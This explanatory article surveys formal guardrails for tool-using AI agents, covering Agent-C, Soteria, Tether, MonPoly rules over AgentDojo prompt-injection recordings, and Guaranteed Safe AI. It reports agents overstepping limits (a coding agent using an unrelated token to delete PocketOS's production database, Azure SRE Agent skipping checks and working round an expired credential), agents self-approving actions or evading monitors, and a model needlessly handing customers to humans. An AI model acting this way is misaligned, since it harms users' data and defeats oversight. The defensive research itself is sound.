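Customers in the airline tasks ask for forbidden things far more often than most real customers would. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the 50 tasks into 24 that call for a refusal and 26 that call for a change to the database. So many forbidden requests make gates look more useful than they might be in practice. A gate that stops 90% of forbidden calls and wrongly blocks 2% of permitted ones would make 450 correct blocks and 10 wrong ones if half of 1,000 calls were forbidden. If only 1% were forbidden, it would make 9 correct blocks and about 20 wrong ones. Its error rates are the same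 in both cases, but in the second, users would mostly notice its mistakes because they outnumber its correct blocks.

The policy is also short and unusually clear. Yao and colleagues designed the simplest rules they could and revised the customers' instructions until each task had a single correct outcome. This made scoring easier, but it removed the ambiguous cases that make real policies hard to formalize. Length alone can also cause difficulty. When Zwerdling and colleagues added irrelevant rules to the policy document, their system's score for matching passages to tools fell by 9% to 18%.

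With so few tasks, it is easy to fit a gate to the test. *Reason Less, Verify More* derives its gates from the policy and evaluates them on the same 50 tasks used to choose the final set. The gain also depends on which tasks are chosen. It was 30 points on eight tasks selected for the kind of error the gates prevent, compared with 12 on all 50. Even with all 50 tasks, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 points.

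The same researchers looked for a second benchmark where their gates could help but found none. The closest was WorkBench, a simulated office whose tools also carry out forbidden actions. They wrote five gates for it, but only one blocked anything, because the tasks rarely lead an agent to break a rule.

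## Experiments with rules over sequences of actions

A company may let an agent read confidential files and email suppliers, but it probably doesn't want the agent to email a supplier after reading a confidential file. A gate that checks each call on its own can't prevent this, because both calls are permitted, so it needs a rule about the sequence of actions. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested such rules by enforcing them on live agents or running them over recordings of attacks.

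### The same email, allowed and then blocked

Schneider's example rule forbids all messages once a program has read a file, which would make most office agents useless. A narrower rule covers only confidential files and outside recipients:

```
for every step j and recipient r:
    if   call j = send_email(r)  and  outside(r)
    then there is no earlier step i and file f with
         call i = read_file(f)  and  confidential(f)
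```

Suppose that an agent makes four calls:

| Step | Call | Confidential file read earlier? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_file("price-list.pdf") | No | Allowed |
| 2 | send_email("supplier@example.com") | No | Allowed |
| 3 | read_file("salaries.xlsx") | No | Allowed |
| 4 | send_email("supplier@example.com") | Yes, at step 3 | Blocked |

The calls at steps 2 and 4 are identical, so a gate that checks only the current call must allow both or block both. To treat them differently, the gate only has to record whether the agent has read a confidential file, as in Schneider's example. AWS's Dogwood language can express such rules.

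The rule does not depend on what the email contains, so after step 3 it would also block a lunch invitation to the supplier. A more exact rule would block only emails that contain data from the file. Such a rule is practical to enforce when a value passes unchanged from one tool to another, such as a refund amount copied from a reservation record, but much harder when a model can restate the salaries in its own words.

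### Checking a call against the past and the possible future

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, a system developed mainly at the University of Illinois that runs Z3 on every tool call. Its rule language has five basic forms:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before(A, B) | Every call to A has an earlier call to B |
| After(A, B) | Every call to A has a later call to B |
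| Seq(A, B) | The trace contains a call to A and later a call to B |
| Forall(A) | Every call to A meets a condition |
| Exists(A) | At least one call to A meets a condition |

Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the current state of the database. In a simulated shop, for example, the agent may open an order only if an earlier lookup returned the customer who owns that order. Agent-C gets the owner's identity from a function written by the tool's developer rather than from the agent.

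When the model proposes a call, Agent-C gives Z3 the rules, the history and the proposed call, and leaves all later steps open. Z3 then searches for a continuation that satisfies every rule. For example, if a rule requires a customer lookup before opening an order, and the agent's first call opens an order, no continuation can satisfy that rule. Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", and Agent-C rejects the call.

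A rule about later actions works differently. Suppose the agent must close every file it opens. When it tries to open a file, Z3 can assume a later "close" call, so the formula is satisfiable and Agent-C allows the file to be opened. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds a final event after which no more calls can happen. If the file is still open, the formula is unsatisfiable and the session ends with an error, but the file stays open.

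A satisfiability gate permitted the 30-hour airline cancellation by assuming a missing fact. Agent-C's query is safer because the history and database values are fixed, and the solver can assume only future calls that the agent is still free to make. Agent-C also permits a call only if the solver returns "satisfiable", so a timeout never lets a call through.

A solver can also find conflicts that a program testing one rule at a time would miss. Suppose every seat hold must lead to a payment, and no payment may follow a fraud alert. If the agent requests a hold after an alert, the hold breaks neither rule yet, but it requires a payment that the second rule forbids. Z3 checks the rules together and finds that no later actions can satisfy both, so Agent-C blocks the hold.

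### How Agent-C steers the model

A rejected call never reaches the tool, and the model has to write another. With an open model, Agent-C can control the generation. It runs the check after the model writes the tool's name and arguments. If the call fails the check, Agent-C deletes the text back to the start of the tool's name and has the model choose again, with a penalty for making the same choice.

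Commercial providers don't give developers the token probabilities this method needs, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole reply and prompts the model again. Both methods enforce the rules, but deleting only the rejected call used 54% fewer output tokens on airline tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation so that the model can try something else.

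The developers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They also wrote 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They measured conformance, the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule, and the share of tasks it completed without breaking one. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% for all five models. Three of them illustrate the effect on completed tasks:

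| Tasks | Model | Conformance, no guardrail | Completed within the rules, no guardrail | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Shop | GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline | Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

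The weaker model gained the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of the airline tasks, but preventing those violations raised its completion rate by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of those runs probably failed anyway. On the adversarial shop tasks, the same model achieved the forbidden goal in 5 of 17 cases without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C.

Some of the rules check less than the policy requires. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before certain changes, so the developers added a tool that records the confirmation in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so it could record a confirmation the customer never gave, and Z3 would accept it. Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formula checks only that the payment's identifier contains "gift_card", so the tool or another rule has to check whose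 card it is.

### Verifying a plan before the first call

Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitors gave guarantees only for single steps or short stretches of a run. They rank enforcement over whole plans among the most important open problems. Agent-C checks the entire history, but it can check each step only when the model proposes it, and by then the agent may have already taken an earlier step that it can't undo. *Soteria*, by researchers at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, addresses this by having a model write a plan and verifying the plan before any tool runs.

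Soteria needs two kinds of formal statement, tool contracts and policy rules. A tool contract specifies what must be true of a tool's inputs and what will then be true of its output. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and return a confirmation number. Policy rules apply to the trace, which is the agent's sequence of actions. They can require, for instance, that before every cancellation the agent check that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights.

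The plan itself is a set of states joined by transitions. Each transition can call one tool, and a condition called a guard determines when the agent may take it. In a simplified version of the researchers' example, a model has written this plan to cancel a reservation:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(id)        -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours_since(resv.created)   -> CHECK_RULES
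CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                      -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                         -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel_reservation(id)            -> DONE
```

The plan forgets to check for flown flights. To find such mistakes, Soteria generates verification conditions, which are formulas that must hold if the plan is correct. It gives them to Dafny, the verifier that AWS used for its authorization engine, and Dafny uses Z3 to try to prove them. The conditions cover three requirements:

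- **Contracts.** Whenever the plan calls a tool, the facts established so far must guarantee that the inputs are valid.
- **Progress.** The plan must never get stuck. The two branches at CHECK_RULES cover every number of hours. If they covered only "less than 24" and "more than 24", the proof would fail because of the case of exactly 24 hours.
- **Policy.** Every path through the plan must satisfy every rule about the trace.

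To check the policy, Soteria adds a step counter and a log for each relevant tool. These exist only in the proof. At each end state, Dafny has to prove the following:

```
for every entry c in the cancellation log
there is an entry k in the flown-check log with
    k.step < c.step
    k.reservation = c.reservation
    k.result = "nothing flown"
```

On the path to DONE, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-check log has none, so the proof fails. Soteria reports the failed rule to the planning model, which revises the plan. A plan that adds the flown check but cancels whatever the result would also fail, because Dafny checks both possible results.

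In the main experiments, the model had eight attempts to repair a plan. It could also build plans from sub-plans that Soteria had already verified, such as one for cancellations and one for refunds. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

If no plan passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. The agent may also depart from its plan, so a monitor checks every live call against the contracts and rules, without running a solver. For example, if the agent looks up a reservation and immediately tries to cancel it, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message to check for flown flights first. Once that check returns "nothing flown", the monitor allows the same cancellation.

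The agent also sees the remaining steps of its plan as a flowchart, which it doesn't have to follow. A strict mode offers more control by permitting only the calls in the plan, but it would stop the agent from looking up a second reservation that the customer mentioned.

### Where Soteria's gains come from

The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The tasks came from τ²-bench's airline and shop and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files, documents and other software. Soteria reached 100% conformance for every model on every benchmark. The alternatives, which included a language model as judge and two rule-based monitors, reached at most 93%. Soteria also completed more tasks without a violation than the best alternative, by between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points:

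| Model | Airline: best alternative → Soteria | Shop: best alternative → Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative → Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

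Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, in the shop, but little of it came from preventing violations. Without a guardrail, the model completed only 53.5% of the tasks, even when violations were not counted as failures. It often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. With a plan that specified when to act, it made the exchange.

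Verifying the plan prevented few violations by itself. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini had 74% conformance with an unverified plan, 80% with a verified plan, and 100% once the live monitor was added. For Gemini 3 Flash, verification raised conformance from 54% to 56%, and the monitor again accounted for most of the remaining improvement.

The main results also come from one run per task. A repeat on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini used five runs per method and gave Soteria only three attempts at a plan. Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks within the rules and the rule-based monitor AgentSpec completed 48.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

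On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guardrail completed 13 of the 43 tasks but broke a rule in 8 of them. With Soteria, it completed 8 tasks and broke no rules. Which result is better depends on how much the violations matter. Many of the violations on this benchmark were skipped precautions, such as not reading a file back after writing it, so some users would prefer the 13 completed tasks.

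### What full conformance measures

Soteria's conformance score uses the same 98 rules as its monitor. The monitor blocks any call that would break one of them, so a violation can occur only if a call bypasses the monitor, the monitor has a bug, or the agent stops before doing something a rule requires. A score of 100% therefore shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules match the airline's policy.

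That match depended on manual work. A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers compared them with the policy clause by clause and wrote the missing ones by hand. They made later corrections after they had seen how agents behaved on the test tasks.

Some of the published rules are looser than the airline's policy. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the compensation formula accepts either amount without checking which happened. An agent could therefore pay a family of three $300 for a delay instead of $150 and still score as conformant. The formula for customer cancellations accepts any insured booking, while the researchers' sample plan allows insured customers to cancel only for health or weather reasons.

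The score can also count a correct outcome as a failure. In one run without a guardrail, the final database matched the benchmark's answer, but the agent had never called the tool that checks whether any flights have already been flown. The rule requires that call even if none have been flown.

A system's score is more informative when it's based on rules the system doesn't enforce. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that combines rules about order with Z3 checks on arguments, and scored it with the benchmarks' own compliance checkers. On adapted airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in all five runs on 34% of tasks without the gate and 61% with it. These figures aren't directly comparable with Soteria's conformance, because the agent also has to finish the task in all five runs. The group created this benchmark, so the test wasn't fully independent. Outside checkers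 can also be wrong. The group left a third benchmark out of its main results because that benchmark's checker ignored tool-call arguments and accepted some incorrect runs.

### Rules run over recorded attacks

Researchers can also test trace rules without running an agent. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied rules to recordings from two collections of attacks. The first, AgentDojo, contains runs in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. The second, STAC, contains 483 attacks, each a sequence of calls in which every call except the last looks harmless.

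The rules use metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means a rule can refer to particular things, such as a payee, and "metric" means it can include time limits. An existing program, MonPoly, evaluates such rules on a log. The researchers began with five general rules, which require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device's settings.

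On recordings of GPT-4o in AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. In STAC, they flagged 71.8% of the attacks, and three other monitors flagged the same share. About half of the successful AgentDojo attacks triggered an alert before the final harmful call, when a live gate could still have stopped them.

We can learn little about temporal logic from these results, because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore flags every payment, and a list of risky tool names would do the same. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks. They also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because customers have good reasons to move money too.

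History helps when the recording contains it. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account appears among the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. A rule that flags payments to unknown accounts can tell these apart:

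| Banking rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any unapproved payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Flag payments to unknown accounts | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The second rule is better but still raises far too many false alarms to block payments automatically. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, the rule would raise about 340 false alarms for every attack it caught.

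An attacker can also corrupt the history. The researchers added one line to each flagged run that listed the attacker's account in the format of a genuine record. The rule then treated the account as known in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged. They fixed this by making the rule trust an account only if it appeared in the response to a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines then worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

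The monitor also needs to check where an approval comes from. In one STAC attack, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The monitor treats the first call as approval and raises no alarm, although the agent may have approved its own action. An early version of the monitor also treated some Slack tools as approvals, because it searched for "ack", short for "acknowledge", and found it in "slack".

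Kekatos and colleagues conclude that current attack benchmarks record too little to test rules about past events properly. None of the attack collections they examined includes real timestamps, so they had to invent logs to test rules such as "consent less than 24 hours old". AgentDojo can't contain approvals because the user speaks only once, at the start. In τ-bench, where customers and agents converse, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain an approval before a change to the database, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks. A better test would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

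### Cost and recovery after a block

The three approaches differ in when they check the trace and what the agent can do about a violation:

| | Agent-C | Soteria | MonPoly study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The history, the proposed call and whether any continuation obeys the rules | The whole plan, then the history and each proposed call | Recorded runs |
| When a solver runs | On every call | Before the agent carries out a plan | Never; MonPoly evaluates the rules directly |
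| Measured cost | 44% more time per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B | 1.7 to 6.7 times the model cost of an unguarded agent on customer service tasks | At least 52,000 logged events per second |
| After a violation | The model writes a different call | The agent gets the reason and the rest of its plan | The monitor raises an alert |

Soteria is expensive in conversations because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, agents with Soteria cost less to run than unguarded agents for all four models because they wasted fewer steps.

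The MonPoly study can't show how an agent would react to a block. This matters because Sah and colleagues found that blocking most forbidden calls barely raised task success. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two responses to violations, using seven models on artificial procedures of 2 to 50 calls. Blocking the call and warning the agent improved compliance for five of the models. The gate allowed a blocked call if the agent repeated it exactly, but agents rarely did. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four of the models, even compared with having no gate, because they lost the chance to recover.

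The gate that Anand and colleagues built also suggests what to do next. It computes in advance which calls would lead to a dead end and which would bring the agent closer to finishing. For example, if a company's travel policy requires the agent to check the distance before booking a train, and the agent tries to book first, the gate blocks the booking and supplies the exact distance call to make. If an argument breaks a rule, Z3 searches for a permitted value, which none of the single-call experiments tried. The gate also refuses to let the agent finish while a required step is missing, up to a limit on the number of calls.

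The advice seems to account for much of the benefit. Without a gate, the open model Gemma 4 succeeded in all five runs on 16% of the adapted shop tasks. It did so on 19% with AgentSpec, which enforced rules from the same translation process but gave no such advice, and on 40% with the advice.

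## Where logical checks fail on open-ended actions

Most of the tools in the experiments so far take names, numbers and dates as arguments. Coding agents and many office agents also take open-ended actions, whose effects nobody can read from a few typed arguments. They run shell commands (text instructions to a computer's operating system), write and run programs, and send emails in their own words. A gate can still check these actions, but its rules have less to work with:

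| Action | What a rule can refer to | What it can't refer to |
|---|---|---|
| A refund with an order number, an amount and a payment method | All three fields, and any record the gate can look up with them | Whether the customer is telling the truth about a broken product |
| A shell command that deletes the folder named in a variable | The name of the command and the text of its arguments | Which folder will disappear, unless the gate knows the variable's value at that moment |
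| A program that the agent has just written | Its language, the libraries it names, and the permissions of the account that runs it | What it will do on every possible input |
| An email to a customer | The recipient, the attachments and particular words | Whether it promises a refund, or gives away a secret in different words |

If the refund tool works properly, its three fields determine what the payment system will do. A shell command's effect depends on the files and settings of the machine that runs it as well as its text, and an email's effect depends on how a person reads it.

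### Four limits

Some rules rely on a concept that has no agreed formal definition. Suppose a shop tells its agent to use good judgement with an upset customer. A solver would need a variable for "upset" and a formula for "good judgement", and two experienced managers would write different ones. The shop could substitute a precise rule, such as giving a $20 voucher to anyone who has waited more than an hour. A guardrail can enforce that exactly, but it is a different rule, and it offers nothing to a customer who is in tears after waiting ten minutes.

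A clear rule can still fail when the facts are false or incomplete. Microsoft engineers give an example from Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. Its instructions required five safety checks before it shut down a virtual machine. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a past case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. A gate that required five recorded passes would have blocked this, but it wouldn't have helped if the logging service had stayed up and wrongly reported that nobody was using the machine. AWS says that Greenlight's analysis similarly assumes tools' reports are true. The agent may also supply the false fact itself, like the models that invented customer identifiers in *The Verifier Tax*.

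No procedure can predict what every program will do, so a check that examines programs before they run and blocks every harmful one must also block some harmless ones. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes whichever folder is listed in a settings file. The file usually lists a folder of temporary files, but it could list any other folder by the time the script runs. The check therefore has to block the script, and the agent can't clear its temporary files.

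An agent can also cause harm when every step it takes is permitted. In another case that Microsoft describes, Azure SRE Agent found a credential that a customer had left in their code. The agent repeated the credential in its report and saved it to memory with a reminder not to use it. Reading code, reporting findings and saving notes were all part of its job, but the secret now existed in two more places that nobody would think to clean up. A rule could forbid saving credentials, but someone would have to think of it in advance, and the gate would have to recognize a credential in ordinary text.

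### A database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a copy of a system used for testing) when it ran into a mismatched credential. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

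To do that, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one web request, and nine seconds later the live data was gone. Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest separate backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its head of solutions, Abdelwahab.

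PocketOS instructed the agent never to guess, but "guess" has no formal definition. It also forbade the agent from running destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A gate could enforce that second rule, but it would have let the deletion through because the request to Railway wasn't a git command.

A gate could also have allowed the deletion because its facts were wrong or incomplete. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but a gate that relied on the agent to identify the environment could have received the same wrong answer. A rule that permits deletion whenever a backup exists would also have failed, because the backups were stored in the volume being deleted.

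The request named the operation, "volumeDelete", in plain text, so undecidability played no part. No system treated any step as forbidden. The agent could read the file, and Railway's interface accepted the token. According to Abdelwahab, that interface had always run whatever operation an authenticated caller named.

A simple rule at Railway would have stopped the deletion:

```
permit operation(target) with token t
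when  operation is in t.allowed_operations
and   target.environment is in t.allowed_environments
```

If each token listed the operations it permits, a token for managing domains would list only "add domain" and "remove domain", and Railway would have refused to delete anything else with it. Enforcing this rule at runtime doesn't require a solver. A solver could have exposed the danger earlier by searching for operations that a domain token permitted but its owner never meant to allow, but only if Railway had recorded each token's permissions in a form the solver could analyze.

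Railway could have written that rule without foreseeing an AI agent or this particular mistake, because it only needed to foresee that a token made for one job might one day be used for another. Crane says customers had been asking for restricted tokens for years. The danger of the operation itself had also become apparent eleven days earlier, when a customer reported in a support thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, that they had used the same call to delete the wrong volume.

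To protect itself with a gate around the agent, PocketOS would have had to foresee much more: that the agent might search for credentials, that a token for domains could delete data, and that a job in staging could reach production. It could then have blocked Railway's address or moved the token. A filter for "volumeDelete" in commands would have caught this request, but it would have missed a program that built the same request at runtime.

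Railway has since changed its interface so that users can undo any deletion for 48 hours. Its web dashboard already worked that way, as a Railway employee explained in another thread, *Postgress volume lost*. The delay gives people time to notice and undo a wrong deletion, and nobody has to predict why it might be wrong.

### Narrower tools and credentials

One remedy is to turn open-ended actions back into typed ones. Instead of a shell, an agent could have a tool called "restart_service" that takes only the name of a service. All the methods for refunds then apply, so a gate can check the name against a list and a solver can analyze the rule in advance. However, somebody has to build a tool for each task, and the agent can do only what the builders thought of. This approach therefore works better for handling refunds than for investigating faults nobody has seen before.

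Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent lists separate tools for commands that read and commands that write, such as one for reading from Azure and another for changing it. Administrators can also add rules that match patterns in the arguments. The tool's name reliably shows whether a command reads or writes, but everything else about the command reaches the gate as text.

In August 2026, after a year in production, Microsoft described a larger redesign. The agent can still run any command, but only inside its own small virtual machine. The credentials, the policies and the software that enforces those policies are outside, and the virtual machine can contact only the network addresses that a rule permits. An early test had shown why this separation mattered. When the agent's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, expired, the agent read its own source code, reconstructed the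 login procedure and got a researcher to complete it.

Programs inside the virtual machine now receive a placeholder instead of a real credential. When a program sends a request, a proxy outside the machine checks the placeholder and replaces it with a short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, the agent can write any "git push" command, but the proxy lets the request through only if it makes the approved kind of change to the approved repository. The request is nearly as easy to check as a refund, even though the command is open-ended.

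The placeholders don't help when a permitted command returns a secret as data, so Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tools' output. Microsoft also reports that the agent could perform a blocked action through a channel the checks didn't cover. It doesn't say how many harmful actions the redesign has prevented.

### Denying by default and asking a person

A developer who can't list every dangerous action can instead list the safe ones and hold everything else for approval. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a personal assistant that works this way. It treats every tool as able to change data unless the tool's description marks it as read-only, so new tools need approval by default. When the model calls such a tool, the server queues the call and shows it to the user. An approval lasts at most ten minutes and covers only the exact call the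 user saw.

Lambert writes that this kind of control would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. That holds only if the control covered the shell, because the agent deleted the volume with a shell command, not a dedicated deletion tool. A shell isn't read-only, so Lambert's rule would have required approval for every command. A developer would have had to notice one harmful web request among a day's routine commands, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts missed the dangerous command.

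Azure SRE Agent currently reads without approval, waits for a person to approve any changes, and can't delete anything. Microsoft considers this safe but says it leaves people "operating the system one click at a time". Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each action by its operation, its target and the strength of the evidence for it, so that low-risk actions can go ahead without approval. The score is a judgement rather than a proof, and Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design. Approval works less well for open-ended actions because undecided cases are common.

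### Checking effects instead of text

Instead of predicting what a command will do, a gate can run it somewhere harmless and observe the effects. Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind and its partners, does this for coding agents. It runs each command in a temporary layer on top of the real file system, so the command can read the real files but its changes go into the layer. Tether records the command's system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A proxy holds outgoing network requests until the policy permits them. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the file changes to the real system. Otherwise it discards them.

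A single command can make thousands of system calls, so Tether translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy", "upload" and "escalate privilege". It also gives every file a sensitivity label and updates the labels as data moves. In simplified form, with "max" meaning the more sensitive of two labels, the updates are:

```
read(file)          label(agent) becomes max(label(agent), label(file))
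write(file)         label(file)  becomes max(label(file), label(agent))
copy(a, b)          label(b)     becomes label(a)
upload(file, host)  permitted only if max(label(agent), label(file))
                    is Public, or the host is approved
```

Suppose an agent uploads a public status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether permits the first and blocks the second because the copy gave the report a confidential label. The label would also follow the inventory through any number of intermediate files. The model doesn't see a file's contents when the agent copies it, so the agent's own label stays public and it can still upload other files. This is more precise than a rule that blocks all messages after an agent has touched a confidential file.

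Tether can't track what a program does with data in its memory. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the data as having moved from the first to the second. This rule is conservative but causes false alarms. For example, a search through all the files on a machine counts as reading every secret on it.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, so the same text is used to enforce the policy and to prove its properties. They proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy for sequences of actions of any length, including that secret data never enters the agent's context. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them. The proofs concern the 11 abstract actions, so they hold in practice only if Tether translates system calls correctly. The researchers tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and with an agent that tried to get past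 the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version, and in none after two rounds of repairs. The system also relies on Lean's runtime, and the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the runtime beneath a program that had been proved correct.

### What Tether caught

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which a coding agent does ordinary work, sometimes with a harmful side task. They compared Tether with the language-model judge in Claude Code's auto mode, which they ran once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy in its instructions:

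| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| | Auto mode | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| | Auto mode | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace and model every action. The researchers found that 28.2% of the runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second need somebody to interpret content, as when an agent adds malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit. They conclude that no formal monitor can handle those runs. In many other runs, the agent uses a database or leaves a program running in the background. Tether can detect these actions and stop the agent, but it can't yet distinguish a harmful query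 from a harmless one.

On LinuxArena, the language model with the policy missed only two harmful runs and blocked about a third as many harmless ones as Tether did. However, Tether's decisions don't vary from run to run, and engineers can trace each of its mistakes to a cause. The researchers refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, an advantage that a company's first policy wouldn't have. Even with that refinement, if one run in 1,000 were harmful, Tether's overall false-alarm rate of 4.7% would mean that it blocked about 47 harmless runs for every harmful run.

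Tether could have stopped the PocketOS deletion if someone had labelled the file containing the token as secret, or had left Railway off the list of permitted hosts. The need for either precaution is easier to foresee than the deletion. Without either one, Tether would have detected only a request to a permitted host. It could have discarded changes to local files, but it cannot undo a deletion on Railway's servers.

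### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious response to these limits is to model the world an agent acts on, not just the agent's computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

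For an agent that doses patients, the world model would describe how a drug builds up in the body, and the specification would set a maximum concentration. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of doses the agent can give would raise the concentration above that maximum. In principle, this addresses cases where every step is permitted but the outcome is harmful, because the proof concerns the outcome.

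Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it holds in the physical world only as far as the model matches that world. The harms that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, involve bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a good model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get. And a proof supplied with a machine doesn't show that this particular machine matches it, so somebody still has to inspect the machine.

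The 2024 proposal concedes part of this, since it promises safety only relative to the world model. Nora Ammann, a co-author, answered critics in 2025 that a useful guarantee doesn't require a complete model of the world. A model can include its own uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and the first applications can be in limited domains. With the drug, for example, the proof could cover the whole plausible range of rates at which patients clear it, so nobody would need to know each patient's exact rate. This answer is good where experts know which quantities matter and roughly how far they vary, but weak for an email to an upset customer, because no one has a model of the customer that could support a proof.

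Tether can be read as a small version of the three-part design, with the 11 actions as its world model, the seven properties as its specification, and Lean as its verifier. It works because its world is a computer, whose behavior people designed and documented. Even so, the first version of the translation had gaps that an agent could exploit, a small example of Dickson's point about models.

The full programme was still a research goal in May 2026, when Dantas and colleagues searched the literature and found no system that gives a formal safety guarantee for an agent's whole task. Building the world model is a large part of the difficulty. They cite a benchmark in which language models translated descriptions into a planning language that defines a situation and the effects of each action. Between 24.8% and 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

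### Cheaper proofs and the choice of what to prove

The verifier has advanced more than the other parts. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, with proofs of a kind that used to take experts years.

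The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. A fuzz test shows only that a program survived the inputs it received. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that the program would survive *every* input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs came to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes.

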